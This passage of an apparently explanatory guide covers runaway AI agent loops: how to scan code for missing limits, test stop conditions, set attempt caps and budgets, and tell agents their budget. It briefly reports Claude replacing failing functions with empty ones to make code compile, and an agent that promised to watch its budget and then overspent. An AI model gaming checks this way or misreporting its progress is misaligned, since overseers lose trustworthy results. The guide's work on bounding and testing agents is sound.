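| Rule | Good runs stopped by mistake | Runaway runs not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one exit can stop the run | 5.9% | 0.013% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.12% | 0.73% |

Requiring two exits to trigger before a loop stops would spare most of the good runs, but it wouldn't work for the checkout loop. Only the timer can detect a hung call, so no second exit would trigger and the loop wouldn't stop.

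A person may have good reason to let a promising run continue past its limit. The team can allow this without letting anyone veto the stop. The controller ends the run and saves the work, and the person then starts a new run with a new allowance, which the controller records under that person's name. If nobody is available to decide, the run stays stopped.

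## How often are exits missing or broken, and how can they be tested?

Ranking exits by precedence is useful only if the exits exist and work. Some projects have no limit on a loop, which a careful reader can see in the code. Others have a limit in a settings file that the code never enforces, and people usually discover this only when they try to make the loop exceed it.

### Searching code for missing limits

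Hou and colleagues wrote a program, IAL-SCAN, that looks for infinite agentic loops in the source code of AI agents without running it. Frameworks (toolkits for building agents) often hide the repetition, so a search for the word `while` would miss some loops. In LangGraph, for example, a programmer defines a graph of steps. One line of code may connect the model to a tool and another may connect the tool back to the model, which creates a loop without a `while` statement.

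IAL-SCAN works in six stages:

1. It records the loops, model calls, tool calls and possible limits in the code, along with anything that grows from one pass to the next, such as a message history. It translates the different terms of eight frameworks into one vocabulary.
2. It links these records in a graph whose arrows show which step can lead to which, including arrows that exist only inside a framework.
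3. It finds groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other. Each group is a possible feedback path, because a run that enters it can keep going round.
4. It drops groups that an agent can't reach, groups that neither make costly calls nor accumulate data, and ordinary repetition such as fetching search results page by page.
5. It works out what decides whether the path repeats, and checks whether a limit covers it.
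6. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the code around the remaining cases and may propose dropping some, but only for reasons that the code supports.

In stage 5, IAL-SCAN keeps exits controlled by the model's output in its graph but doesn't count them as limits. For example, a loop that continues as long as the model's reply requests a tool may stop after two or three turns whenever anyone tries it, but nobody can name a maximum before the run starts, because each reply could contain another request. If the loop is written as `for attempt in range(12)`, the maximum is 12 whatever the model writes. IAL-SCAN also doesn't count an exit as a limit when the decision to continue depends on a tool's result, an error or an outside service.

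### One confirmed failure, step by step

NVIDIA publishes a virtual assistant as a blueprint for other developers. One of its functions asks a model for a reply and tries again if the reply is empty:

1. The function enters a `while True` loop, which has no end of its own.
2. It sends the conversation to the model, together with a list of tools the model may use.
3. If the reply contains text or a tool request, the function returns it and the loop ends.
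4. If the reply contains neither, the function adds a message to the conversation, "Respond with a real output", and goes back to step 2.

In most runs the model presumably answers the first time, so a developer who tries the assistant would see nothing wrong. But if the model keeps returning empty replies, the function keeps calling it, with no retry cap, time limit or token budget to stop it. Each call sends a slightly longer conversation than the last, so if the conversation was already too long for the model to handle well, every retry would make the problem worse. A developer could fix this by replacing `while True` with a loop that tries, say, three times and then raises an error.

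### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. The first five stages produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed each report independently and agreed on 94.6 percent of them. After resolving their disagreements, they confirmed 68 reports in 47 projects as real failures, a precision of 91.9 percent.

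| Pattern | Failures | Share | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 25.0% | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 23.5% | 11 |
| Agents that message each other without a turn limit | 14 | 20.6% | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 13.2% | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 10.3% | 2 |
| Feedback from an evaluator, a subagent or a nested run | 5 | 7.4% | 4 |

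Sixty-five of the 68 failures could run up charges for model calls, and 19 could fill the model's context window. LangGraph and AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, accounted for 45 of the failures. These counts don't show that the two are riskier than the other six, because that comparison would also require the number of projects that use each one.

All six false alarms involved real feedback paths that had limits, but IAL-SCAN couldn't connect them because of where the limits were set. One project relied on a framework's default of three iterations, for example, and two others kept a counter outside the body of the loop. A human reviewer could easily miss these limits too.

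Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, did worse at this job. Hou and colleagues gave it the same underlying model and three minutes per project, and its 140 reports included 50 of the 68 failures. It hit the time limit or an error in 75 of the 264 projects. The comparison favours IAL-SCAN because the 68 failures were ones it had found itself. IAL-SCAN's results also varied between runs, because although its first five stages gave the same 340 candidates all three times, the language model's choices differed. The third run reported only 60 of the 68 failures.

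### Why 47 projects don't give a failure rate

Forty-seven out of 6,549 agent projects is about 0.7 percent, but the other 99.3 percent do not necessarily have working exits.

IAL-SCAN analyzes only Python code, supports only eight frameworks, and reports only failures that are visible in the code's structure. It accepts a limit that comes from a framework's default or a settings file, whether or not the value is sensible. The share of real failures it finds is unknown because there is no complete list to compare its results with. The researchers checked 239 places that only Codex or a simpler model-based search had flagged, and confirmed seven failures that IAL-SCAN had missed. But they ran those two methods only on the 264 projects that had already produced a candidate, not on the remaining 6,285.

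The sample also differs from the agents that companies run. It consists of public projects with at least one GitHub star, and a hobby project counts as much as a product with a million users. A confirmed failure means that the reviewers found a path that could repeat and no strong limit on it, not that a loop ever failed to stop. The study therefore shows that unbounded loops exist in real projects, including one from a large company, but not how common they are.

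### What companies say about their own exits

The IT services company Cognizant (2026) surveyed 250 managers responsible for technology spending at large companies in the United States, Britain and India. Only 32 percent said their organisation had loop or retry breakers, which stop an agent that keeps repeating itself, making these the least common safeguard in the survey. Forty-six percent had defined, for most of their workflows, the point at which a person steps in.

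Ninety-seven percent of respondents had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and 36 percent reported a material effect on budgets or operations. The second figure is more useful, because almost any company that has used agents for a while will have had one session that cost more than expected.

Cognizant sells services for controlling the cost of AI agents, and its article on the survey ends with a link to one of them, so it benefits if companies think their controls are inadequate. The respondents manage spending and may not know what their engineers have built. They might report having no loop breaker when all their company's agents stop after ten turns by default, or report having one that may never have been tested.

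The survey is consistent with the 0.7 percent figure because IAL-SCAN looks for a path with no effective limit of any kind, while Cognizant asked about one type of safeguard. A loop with only an attempt cap would pass the scan but could still count as unprotected in the survey. Neither source measures how many of the existing limits work.

### Limits that existed only on paper

The best evidence on limits that don't work comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who found several in their own software after proving that its loops must stop.

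All 69 loops in their catalogue declared a maximum running time. The software validated this limit when it loaded a loop, displayed it before the run and logged it afterwards, but compared it with the clock only before each attempt. A loop with a declared limit of 120 seconds therefore spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt. The attempt ended only because the program that started the worker had a default timeout of 300 seconds, which the loop's author had never chosen.

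Time limits could have the same gap. Ye and Tan list them as fully enforceable by checking the elapsed time before each action. This works if every action is short, but if one hangs, the next check never runs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues discovered the unrealistic settings mentioned earlier once they enforced the time limit during attempts. Of the 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, but a real coding agent took a median of 48.3 seconds for one turn. The demonstration worker in their tests needed only about 0.4 seconds per attempt, or about four seconds for all ten. The bad settings had gone unnoticed because the unenforced limit never stopped a loop.

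They write that every run with a real agent would have stopped partway through its first attempt, but their timings suggest that not all of them would have. More than half of the turns they measured would have fitted into 60 seconds, unless the software had reserved much of that minute for a final summary.

They count six cases in which something they had declared was not enforced anywhere. In one, the proof of the time limit requires the reserve for the final summary to be less than half of the total time, but the code allowed exactly half whenever the total was an even number of seconds. A test covered this case and passed because its author had copied the expected answer, 30 seconds out of 60, from the code's behavior. A reviewer found the mistake by trying one value after another and checking each against the rule in the proof.

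A scanner like IAL-SCAN might not have flagged any of these loops, since each also had a working attempt cap. To find out whether a particular limit works, somebody has to run the loop in conditions where that limit should fire.

### Delete the enforcement

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest testing any limit by removing the code that enforces it and seeing whether a test fails. If every test still passes, the next update could remove the limit without anyone noticing.

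The checkout team can check whether its automated tests would catch a missing exit. A developer removes the line that compares the number of attempts with 12 and runs the tests. At least one should fail. The developer then restores the line and does the same for the budget, the timer and the no-progress window. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed their new check on running time, a loop with a 2-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds, and the test failed as it should.

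A test that checks only whether the run ended can miss a broken exit, because another exit may have ended the run. If the checkout loop loses its attempt cap, the budget still stops it after ten ordinary attempts. The loop with the 120-second limit would also have passed such a test, because the unrelated timeout stopped it at 300 seconds. Each test should switch the other exits off, or set them much higher, and check both when the run stopped and which limit the controller recorded.

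Deleting an exit may also make the test run forever, as happened to Bhardwaj and colleagues. They recommend giving each such experiment its own deadline. If the deadline expires, the test program should record a timeout as distinct from a pass or a failure. Otherwise a developer might blame a slow machine and overlook strong evidence that the deleted line was doing something.

The tests themselves are worth checking, because they may not run on every operating system. Three of the researchers' test files contained a condition of the form "A or B" in which B no longer worked. On their computers A was true, so Python never evaluated B and every test passed. On a different operating system, the files would have crashed while loading, before running any tests.

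### Give the loop a task that can't pass

The team can test the attempt cap with a checker that rejects everything and a scripted worker that costs nothing. With the other limits off, the controller should stop after 12 attempts and report "halted, attempt cap". With the usual settings, the no-progress window would end the run after attempt 3, before it reached the cap.

The scripted worker should also claim on every attempt that it has finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues pair such a worker with a checker that always rejects the claim, to confirm that a claim alone can't produce the outcome "done".

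The no-progress window needs a different script. The researchers' faulty detector, which compared the files with a snapshot from the start of the run, would have passed a test with a worker that never does anything, because the files would always match the snapshot. The fault appears only if the worker changes something and then stalls:

| Attempt | What the worker does | Files compared with the start of the run | Files compared with the previous attempt |
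|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits the delivery code | Changed | Changed |
| 2 | Nothing | Changed | Unchanged |
| 3 | Nothing | Changed | Unchanged |
| 4 | Nothing | Changed | Unchanged, so a window of 3 ends the run |

A working detector stops this run after attempt 4. The faulty one detects a change every time and lets the run continue to the cap. Ordinary tests had missed the fault because their workers made steady progress, so the window was never supposed to fire.

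A test of a budget shared by several agents needs agents that would together spend more than the budget allows. Khan connected a shared budget of 5 cents to Rig, an existing agent toolkit, and ran four subagents on it. They made 23 calls in total and spent 4 cents. A team that repeats this test should confirm that the program blocked at least one call, since subagents that needed only 4 cents would have stayed within the budget without any enforcement.

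### Hang a tool

To test the timer, the team replaces the test database with a stand-in that accepts a query and never replies. The team can shorten the limit from 90 minutes to a few seconds for the test. The controller should stop the run shortly after the limit and report the timer as the reason. The developer should then look for leftover processes, because the tool may still be running after the controller has stopped waiting for it.

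Exits can be tested with methods from research on how agents cope with broken tools. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) sits between the agent and its tools, so an experimenter can cause errors or long delays, and vary how long a fault persists, without altering the tools. In the checkout loop, an experimenter could make the database hang once to test whether the worker can recover, then make it hang every time to test whether the run ends.

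*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that records a run with working tools, then repeats it with one tool response changed, such as to a timeout. The developer then turns on a proposed fix and runs the agent again with the same fault. This makes it easier to tell whether the fix helped or the model just happened to behave differently.

A test that injects a fault works only if the fault occurs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), timeouts occurred in 99 percent of the trials meant to include them, but faults tied to a particular tool occurred in only 71 to 74 percent, because the agent sometimes never called that tool. The study excluded trials in which no fault occurred, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. If the checkout worker never queries the database, the run may end normally and the team may wrongly conclude that the timer works. The stand-in for the database should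 therefore record whether it received a query.

The timeout in that study is also the wrong kind of fault for testing a timer. It returns an error message, so the call has already ended and the agent can react, whereas a hung call returns nothing. To be realistic, the stand-in should also ignore ordinary requests to stop, as a badly stuck tool would. Bhardwaj and colleagues learned the need for realistic stand-ins from an installation test that used a fake version of Python. The fake accepted every installation, but many real systems refuse them, so the test passed even though the product failed. When they rewrote the test as seven cases, the old product failed five.

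### Kill the process and restart it

The team kills the controller during attempt 5 and restarts it, with the checker still rejecting everything. The run should end after 12 total attempts, counting the interrupted one. If it ends after 17, the restart reset the count. The limits on money and elapsed time need the same check.

The timing of the crash matters, so the team should repeat the test with a crash just before the controller saves its count and another just after. The team should also kill the process several times in one run, because a controller that loses one attempt per crash may look fine after a single restart.

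Finally, testers should try to open the log of a run that crashed and never resumed. For several releases, Bhardwaj and colleagues' software saved each attempt correctly but wrote the files needed to read the log only at the end of a run, so after a crash the log was intact but none of their tools could open it.

### Confirm that a normal run still finishes

A controller that stops every run immediately would pass most of these tests, so the team also needs a task that can succeed. It corrects the delivery test, turns on all the limits at their real values, and checks that the outcome is "done". Bhardwaj and colleagues include this check in their measurements of the attempt cap and the window. Their script reports no results until one run has succeeded and another has stopped because it stalled.

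This test should use the real worker, even though it costs a few dollars and the result can vary. A scripted worker that finishes in 0.4 seconds can't reveal that a time limit is too short for a real model, or that the real agent can't start. In the researchers' loop whose agent returned nothing, the agent couldn't start because the controller had not passed on a setting it needed to load its configuration. The log showed the same outcome as four genuine failures, so only a run that should have succeeded could expose the fault.

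## How high should the limits be, and what is lost by stopping early?

A team can test every exit and still set the limits too low. In the earlier loop, each attempt at a solvable task has a 30 percent chance of passing, so a cap of two attempts would end every run on time but abandon 49 percent of the tasks the worker could have solved.

### The case for persistence

The case for long runs is that a failed attempt costs little compared with an engineer's time, and the AI can use the error messages to correct its next attempt. A large job can also look hopeless for much of the run and still succeed.

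*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a detailed example. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at API prices.

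He used about 50 loops, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.

A cautious limit could easily have ended the project. None of the first draft worked, and the compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. No test can pass until the code compiles, so a no-progress window that counted passing tests would have stopped the loops in the first few days. Sumner's loops worked first through compiler errors, then through commands that crashed, then through failing tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. He later counted 19 regressions (things the port had broken), all since fixed.

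Some of this has outside support. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than any official release, which fits Sumner's claim that Anthropic already ships the Rust version. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the compiler errors at about 1,600, but Sumner more than once gives 16,000, so the lower figure is probably a slip.

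Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and one success doesn't show how many similar projects fail. He also spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting the loops. He tried the process on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the copies of Claude began undoing each other's work, so he had Claude change the loop's instructions. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some failing functions with empty ones, so he added a rule for the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

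The port was also a long series of small tasks, averaging about $114 per file, so it supports a large total budget for a large job but isn't evidence that a loop should try the same small task hundreds of times.

Users of Ralph loops report similar results on a smaller scale. Huntley used one to build a programming language, and Dex left one running for six hours to tidy a codebase, but they too ended their runs by hand.

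### Do the gains flatten?

The gains from running longer usually level off, though some kinds of evidence exaggerate how soon. *BeyondSWE* (2026), which uses coding tasks that go beyond fixing a bug in one project, found that success rose with the number of tokens at first, then flattened or declined. It attributes this to repeated exploration, noisy searches and repairs that didn't work. But harder tasks also take more tokens, so success could decline as token use rises even if every extra token helped.

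*OpenRUA* (2026), in which AI agents control robots, avoids part of this problem by noting when each run first succeeded and calculating how many would have succeeded within each smaller budget. It also found diminishing returns. The choice of model made a large difference:

| Model | Success rate | Median turns | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.0% | 301 | $93.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.5% | 103 | $18.90 |
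| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.0% | 73 | $11.20 |

Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token of the three models but the highest cost per success. A team whose runs keep reaching their limit might therefore do better with a stronger model than with a higher limit.

The most direct way to find out what a limit costs is to remove it. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave agents millions of short questions and a budget of 5 million tokens, far too few to answer each question separately. The agents had to build something cheaper, such as a small model or a program. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit. The researchers then repeated those 21 with the same stated budget but without the forced stop. Some average scores rose sharply:

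| Model and task | With the forced stop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, judging search results | 0.198 | 0.272 |

The tasks use different scores, so only the two figures in each row are comparable. In text detection, guessing would score 0.5. The reruns started from scratch, and with only two runs per model and task, some of the change may be luck.

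Overall, the extra budget made little difference. Sonthalia and colleagues compared each run with the same model's performance when it answered a sample of the questions one at a time. With the forced stop, 48 of the 60 runs did clearly worse than that, and without it 47 did. In many of the weak runs, the agent had chosen to stop. One agent read the first 49 lines of its file, mistook them for the whole workload, and declared itself finished when it had used almost none of its tokens.

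The forced stop was most harmful in the 8 of the 21 runs where the agent hadn't delivered a complete set of answers. An agent that had saved a rough but complete set early on would have lost much less. A team can require this in the task, for example by asking for a working version before any refinements.

### When is another attempt worth its price?

A team can choose an attempt cap by comparing what the next attempt is likely to return with what it costs. Let V be the value of a finished task and c the cost of one attempt. As before, s is the share of tasks that are solvable and p is the chance that an attempt at a solvable task passes. The earlier survival formula gives the chance that a task is solvable after k failures:

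```
q(k) = s(1 − p)^k / (s(1 − p)^k + 1 − s)

make another attempt while   p × q(k) × V > c
```

With s = 0.8, p = 0.3, V = $40 and c = $2, the results are:

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Expected return on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | $9.60 |
| 3 | 58% | $6.94 |
| 6 | 32% | $3.84 |
| 8 | 19% | $2.25 |
| 9 | 14% | $1.67 |

The ninth attempt returns more than its $2 cost and the tenth returns less, so the cap is 9. The team doesn't need to look further ahead, because each failure lowers the return on every later attempt. Money already spent doesn't appear in the formula, since stopping won't bring it back.

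With a cap of nine attempts, the loop abandons about 4 percent of solvable tasks. The checkout team's $20 budget allows ten attempts, one more than the rule would give for a $40 task.

The next table shows how the cap changes with s and p when V and c stay the same:

| Share of tasks that are solvable | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| 95% | 28 | 13 | 8 |

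The cap rises when more tasks are solvable. When p is high, a solvable task usually passes early, so a few failures are strong evidence that something is wrong. A lower p makes failures normal and more attempts worthwhile, until p is so low that the task isn't worth starting. In the top left cell, even the first attempt returns only the $2 it costs.

The cap rises much more slowly than the value of the task. If the checkout module were worth $400 instead of $40, the cap would rise only from 9 to 16, because each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible, however much a success would be worth.

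The rule so far treats all solvable tasks as equally hard. With the earlier mix, in which half of them pass with probability 0.5 per attempt and half with 0.1, the cap falls only from 9 attempts to 8, but the loop now gives up on 22 percent of solvable tasks, nearly all of them hard ones. The return also falls more slowly past the cap, so the fifteenth attempt is still worth $1.26, compared with 32 cents when all solvable tasks are equally hard. A team that is unsure how much its tasks vary therefore risks little by setting the cap a few attempts too high.

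#### If attempts learn from earlier ones

Suppose the chance of passing starts at 10 percent and rises by 5 percentage points after each failure, because the worker reads the error messages. The return on the next attempt then peaks at $7.87 on the sixth attempt and falls after that. The cap is 10 attempts, compared with 14 for a worker whose chance stays at 10 percent, because a worker that learns should have solved a solvable task by the tenth attempt.

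Learning can also make the simple rule stop too soon. Suppose a worker needs two attempts to understand the code, with a 2 percent chance of passing each time, and has a 40 percent chance on the third. The first attempt has an expected return of only 64 cents, so a team following the rule would never start. But a plan of up to three attempts has an expected return of about $13.60 for an expected cost of $5.90. In such cases the team has to compare whole plans instead of single attempts.

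The cap is lower for a worker that keeps trying variations of the same idea. If p starts at 0.3 and halves after each failure, the cap drops to 3.

#### Late passes are less trustworthy

The value V also applies only if a pass means the work is correct. Suppose the checker wrongly passes 1.8 percent of incorrect attempts, independently each time. About 5 percent of first-attempt passes would then be false accepts, compared with 23 percent of ninth-attempt passes. If each false accept did $40 of damage, the ninth attempt would cost more than its expected return, so the cap would be 8.

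### Ways to choose the number

Macedo writes that a loop rarely stops at an invented number, because it ends when it meets its goal, stops making progress or reaches its budget. But somebody has to choose the budget, and few teams know their s and p when they start.

#### A percentile of past runs

A team with enough records can set a limit that most successful runs stayed under. With p = 0.3, the 95th percentile of successful runs is nine attempts, the same as the cap from the stopping rule.

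The records need to come from runs with a higher limit than the one the team is considering. If the old limit was 3, every recorded success took three attempts or fewer, so the team would conclude from any percentile that 3 is enough. The 34 percent of solvable tasks that needed more attempts would appear in the records only as failures. To avoid this, the team can let a random sample of runs continue well past the usual limit.

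Limits based on records from one set-up may not suit another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that run coding models and found that one, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose. Their pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and they took similar numbers of turns. A turn cap set for one might suit the other, but a token budget wouldn't. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found that token use also differed between programming languages. One model, Gemma, used 1.4 to 1.9 times as many tokens per success in OCaml as in the other three languages tested. According to the same study, a typical run is a poor basis for an overall budget because the total also includes failures and a few runs that use far more tokens.

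Bhardwaj and colleagues used a percentile to replace the unrealistic time limits in their catalogue. In their 31 measured turns, three quarters took 72.5 seconds or less. They rounded this up to 90 seconds and set:

```
time limit = attempt cap × 90 seconds + reserve for the summary
```

The 90 seconds per attempt sets a total for the whole loop. A loop with ten attempts has 900 seconds to share among them, so one attempt can take four minutes if others are short.

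They rejected the longest turn, 270.6 seconds, as the basis for the time limit. Ten attempts at that length would take 45 minutes, and a run of turns like those they had measured would always hit the attempt cap first. The maximum was also unstable, rising from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds between two rounds of measurement, while the 75th percentile was 72.5 seconds both times.

The second reason is stronger. A 45-minute limit would still catch a hung call, though it would take three times as long. The 90-second figure also comes from easy repairs that a competent agent finishes in one attempt, so a team with harder tasks should measure its own.

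#### The largest acceptable loss

A team without records can set its limit at the most it is willing to lose on a run that produces nothing. This needs no estimate of s or p and suits a first run. The checkout team's $20 could be a limit of this kind.

The limit should depend on how many runs there will be. A loss of $20 may be acceptable once, but a scheduler that starts 500 such runs a night could lose $10,000 by morning, so the team would also need a limit on the total. Basing the limit on acceptable loss also doesn't establish whether $20 is enough to finish the job, so a run may reach the limit only because the team set it cautiously.

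#### Small limits that someone can extend

A team can also start with a small limit and raise it when the results justify it, as Sumner did in going from 3 files to 1,448. The checkout controller might allow three attempts, then three more whenever the last three produced a new best score, up to 12 in total. The checkout run would get one extension and end after attempt 6, as it does with the no-progress window.

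The worker shouldn't decide whether to extend its own limit. In *BAGEN*, all five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, in each of four kinds of task. In runs that later failed, models that had used 60 percent of the budget still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time.

A person can diagnose or repair the task as well as approve another three attempts. After nine failures, the chance that the task is solvable is 14 percent. If a person knew for certain that it was, continuing until it passed would be worth $40 minus an average of $6.67 for further attempts, or about $33. Since that happens only 14 percent of the time, the diagnosis alone is worth about $4.63, which pays for a few minutes of an engineer's time. A person who can also repair the task, for example by correcting the delivery test, could gain $33 less the cost of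 the repair.

A low limit does less harm when the controller saves the work and a person can extend the run, because stopping too early then wastes only some time.

### Should the team tell the model its budget?

An agent that knows its budget could plan for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, using agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Without budget information, the agents left most of a large budget unused. When the researchers raised the limit for each tool from 10 calls to 100, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro increased its searches from 7.9 to only 14.2 per question, and its accuracy rose from 10.3 to 12.6 percent.

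The researchers then added a message after each tool call with the number of calls used and remaining. With a limit of 100 calls, accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and question set, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. With a limit of only 10 calls and the message, the Gemini agent scored 12.8 percent, about the same as with 100 calls and no message. But Liu and colleagues also gave these agents advice on how to search at different budget levels, so the call counts may not explain all of the improvement.

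*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) used a better comparison, at least for coding. Some agents received a sentence stating their budget, some received a filler sentence with no useful information, and others received no added sentence. Under an enforced cap, the filler sentence raised the share of tasks solved by 7.2 percentage points compared with no added sentence, and the budget sentence did no better than the filler. Without the filler sentence as a control, the researchers could have attributed the whole gain to the budget information.

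Enforcing the cap had a much larger effect. It cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but it also lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, 13,720 tokens cost 34 cents. If a solved task is worth $5, enforcing the cap loses an average of $1 per attempted task and saves at most 34 cents.

Budget information doesn't make a model keep to the budget. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models made fewer tool calls when the stated price rose, but they still regularly overspent. Sonthalia and colleagues tested agents that could check their remaining tokens at any time. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it would monitor the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of examples to a model one by one and soon used up the budget.

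Training may work better than a single sentence. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a fuller prompt that reports, after each step, how many tokens the agent used and how many remain. Before the next step, the agent has to state how many it will use and then keep to that number.

The checkout team loses little by telling the worker its budget, as long as the controller still enforces the limit. To find out whether the budget message helps, the team should compare it with both an irrelevant sentence and no added message.
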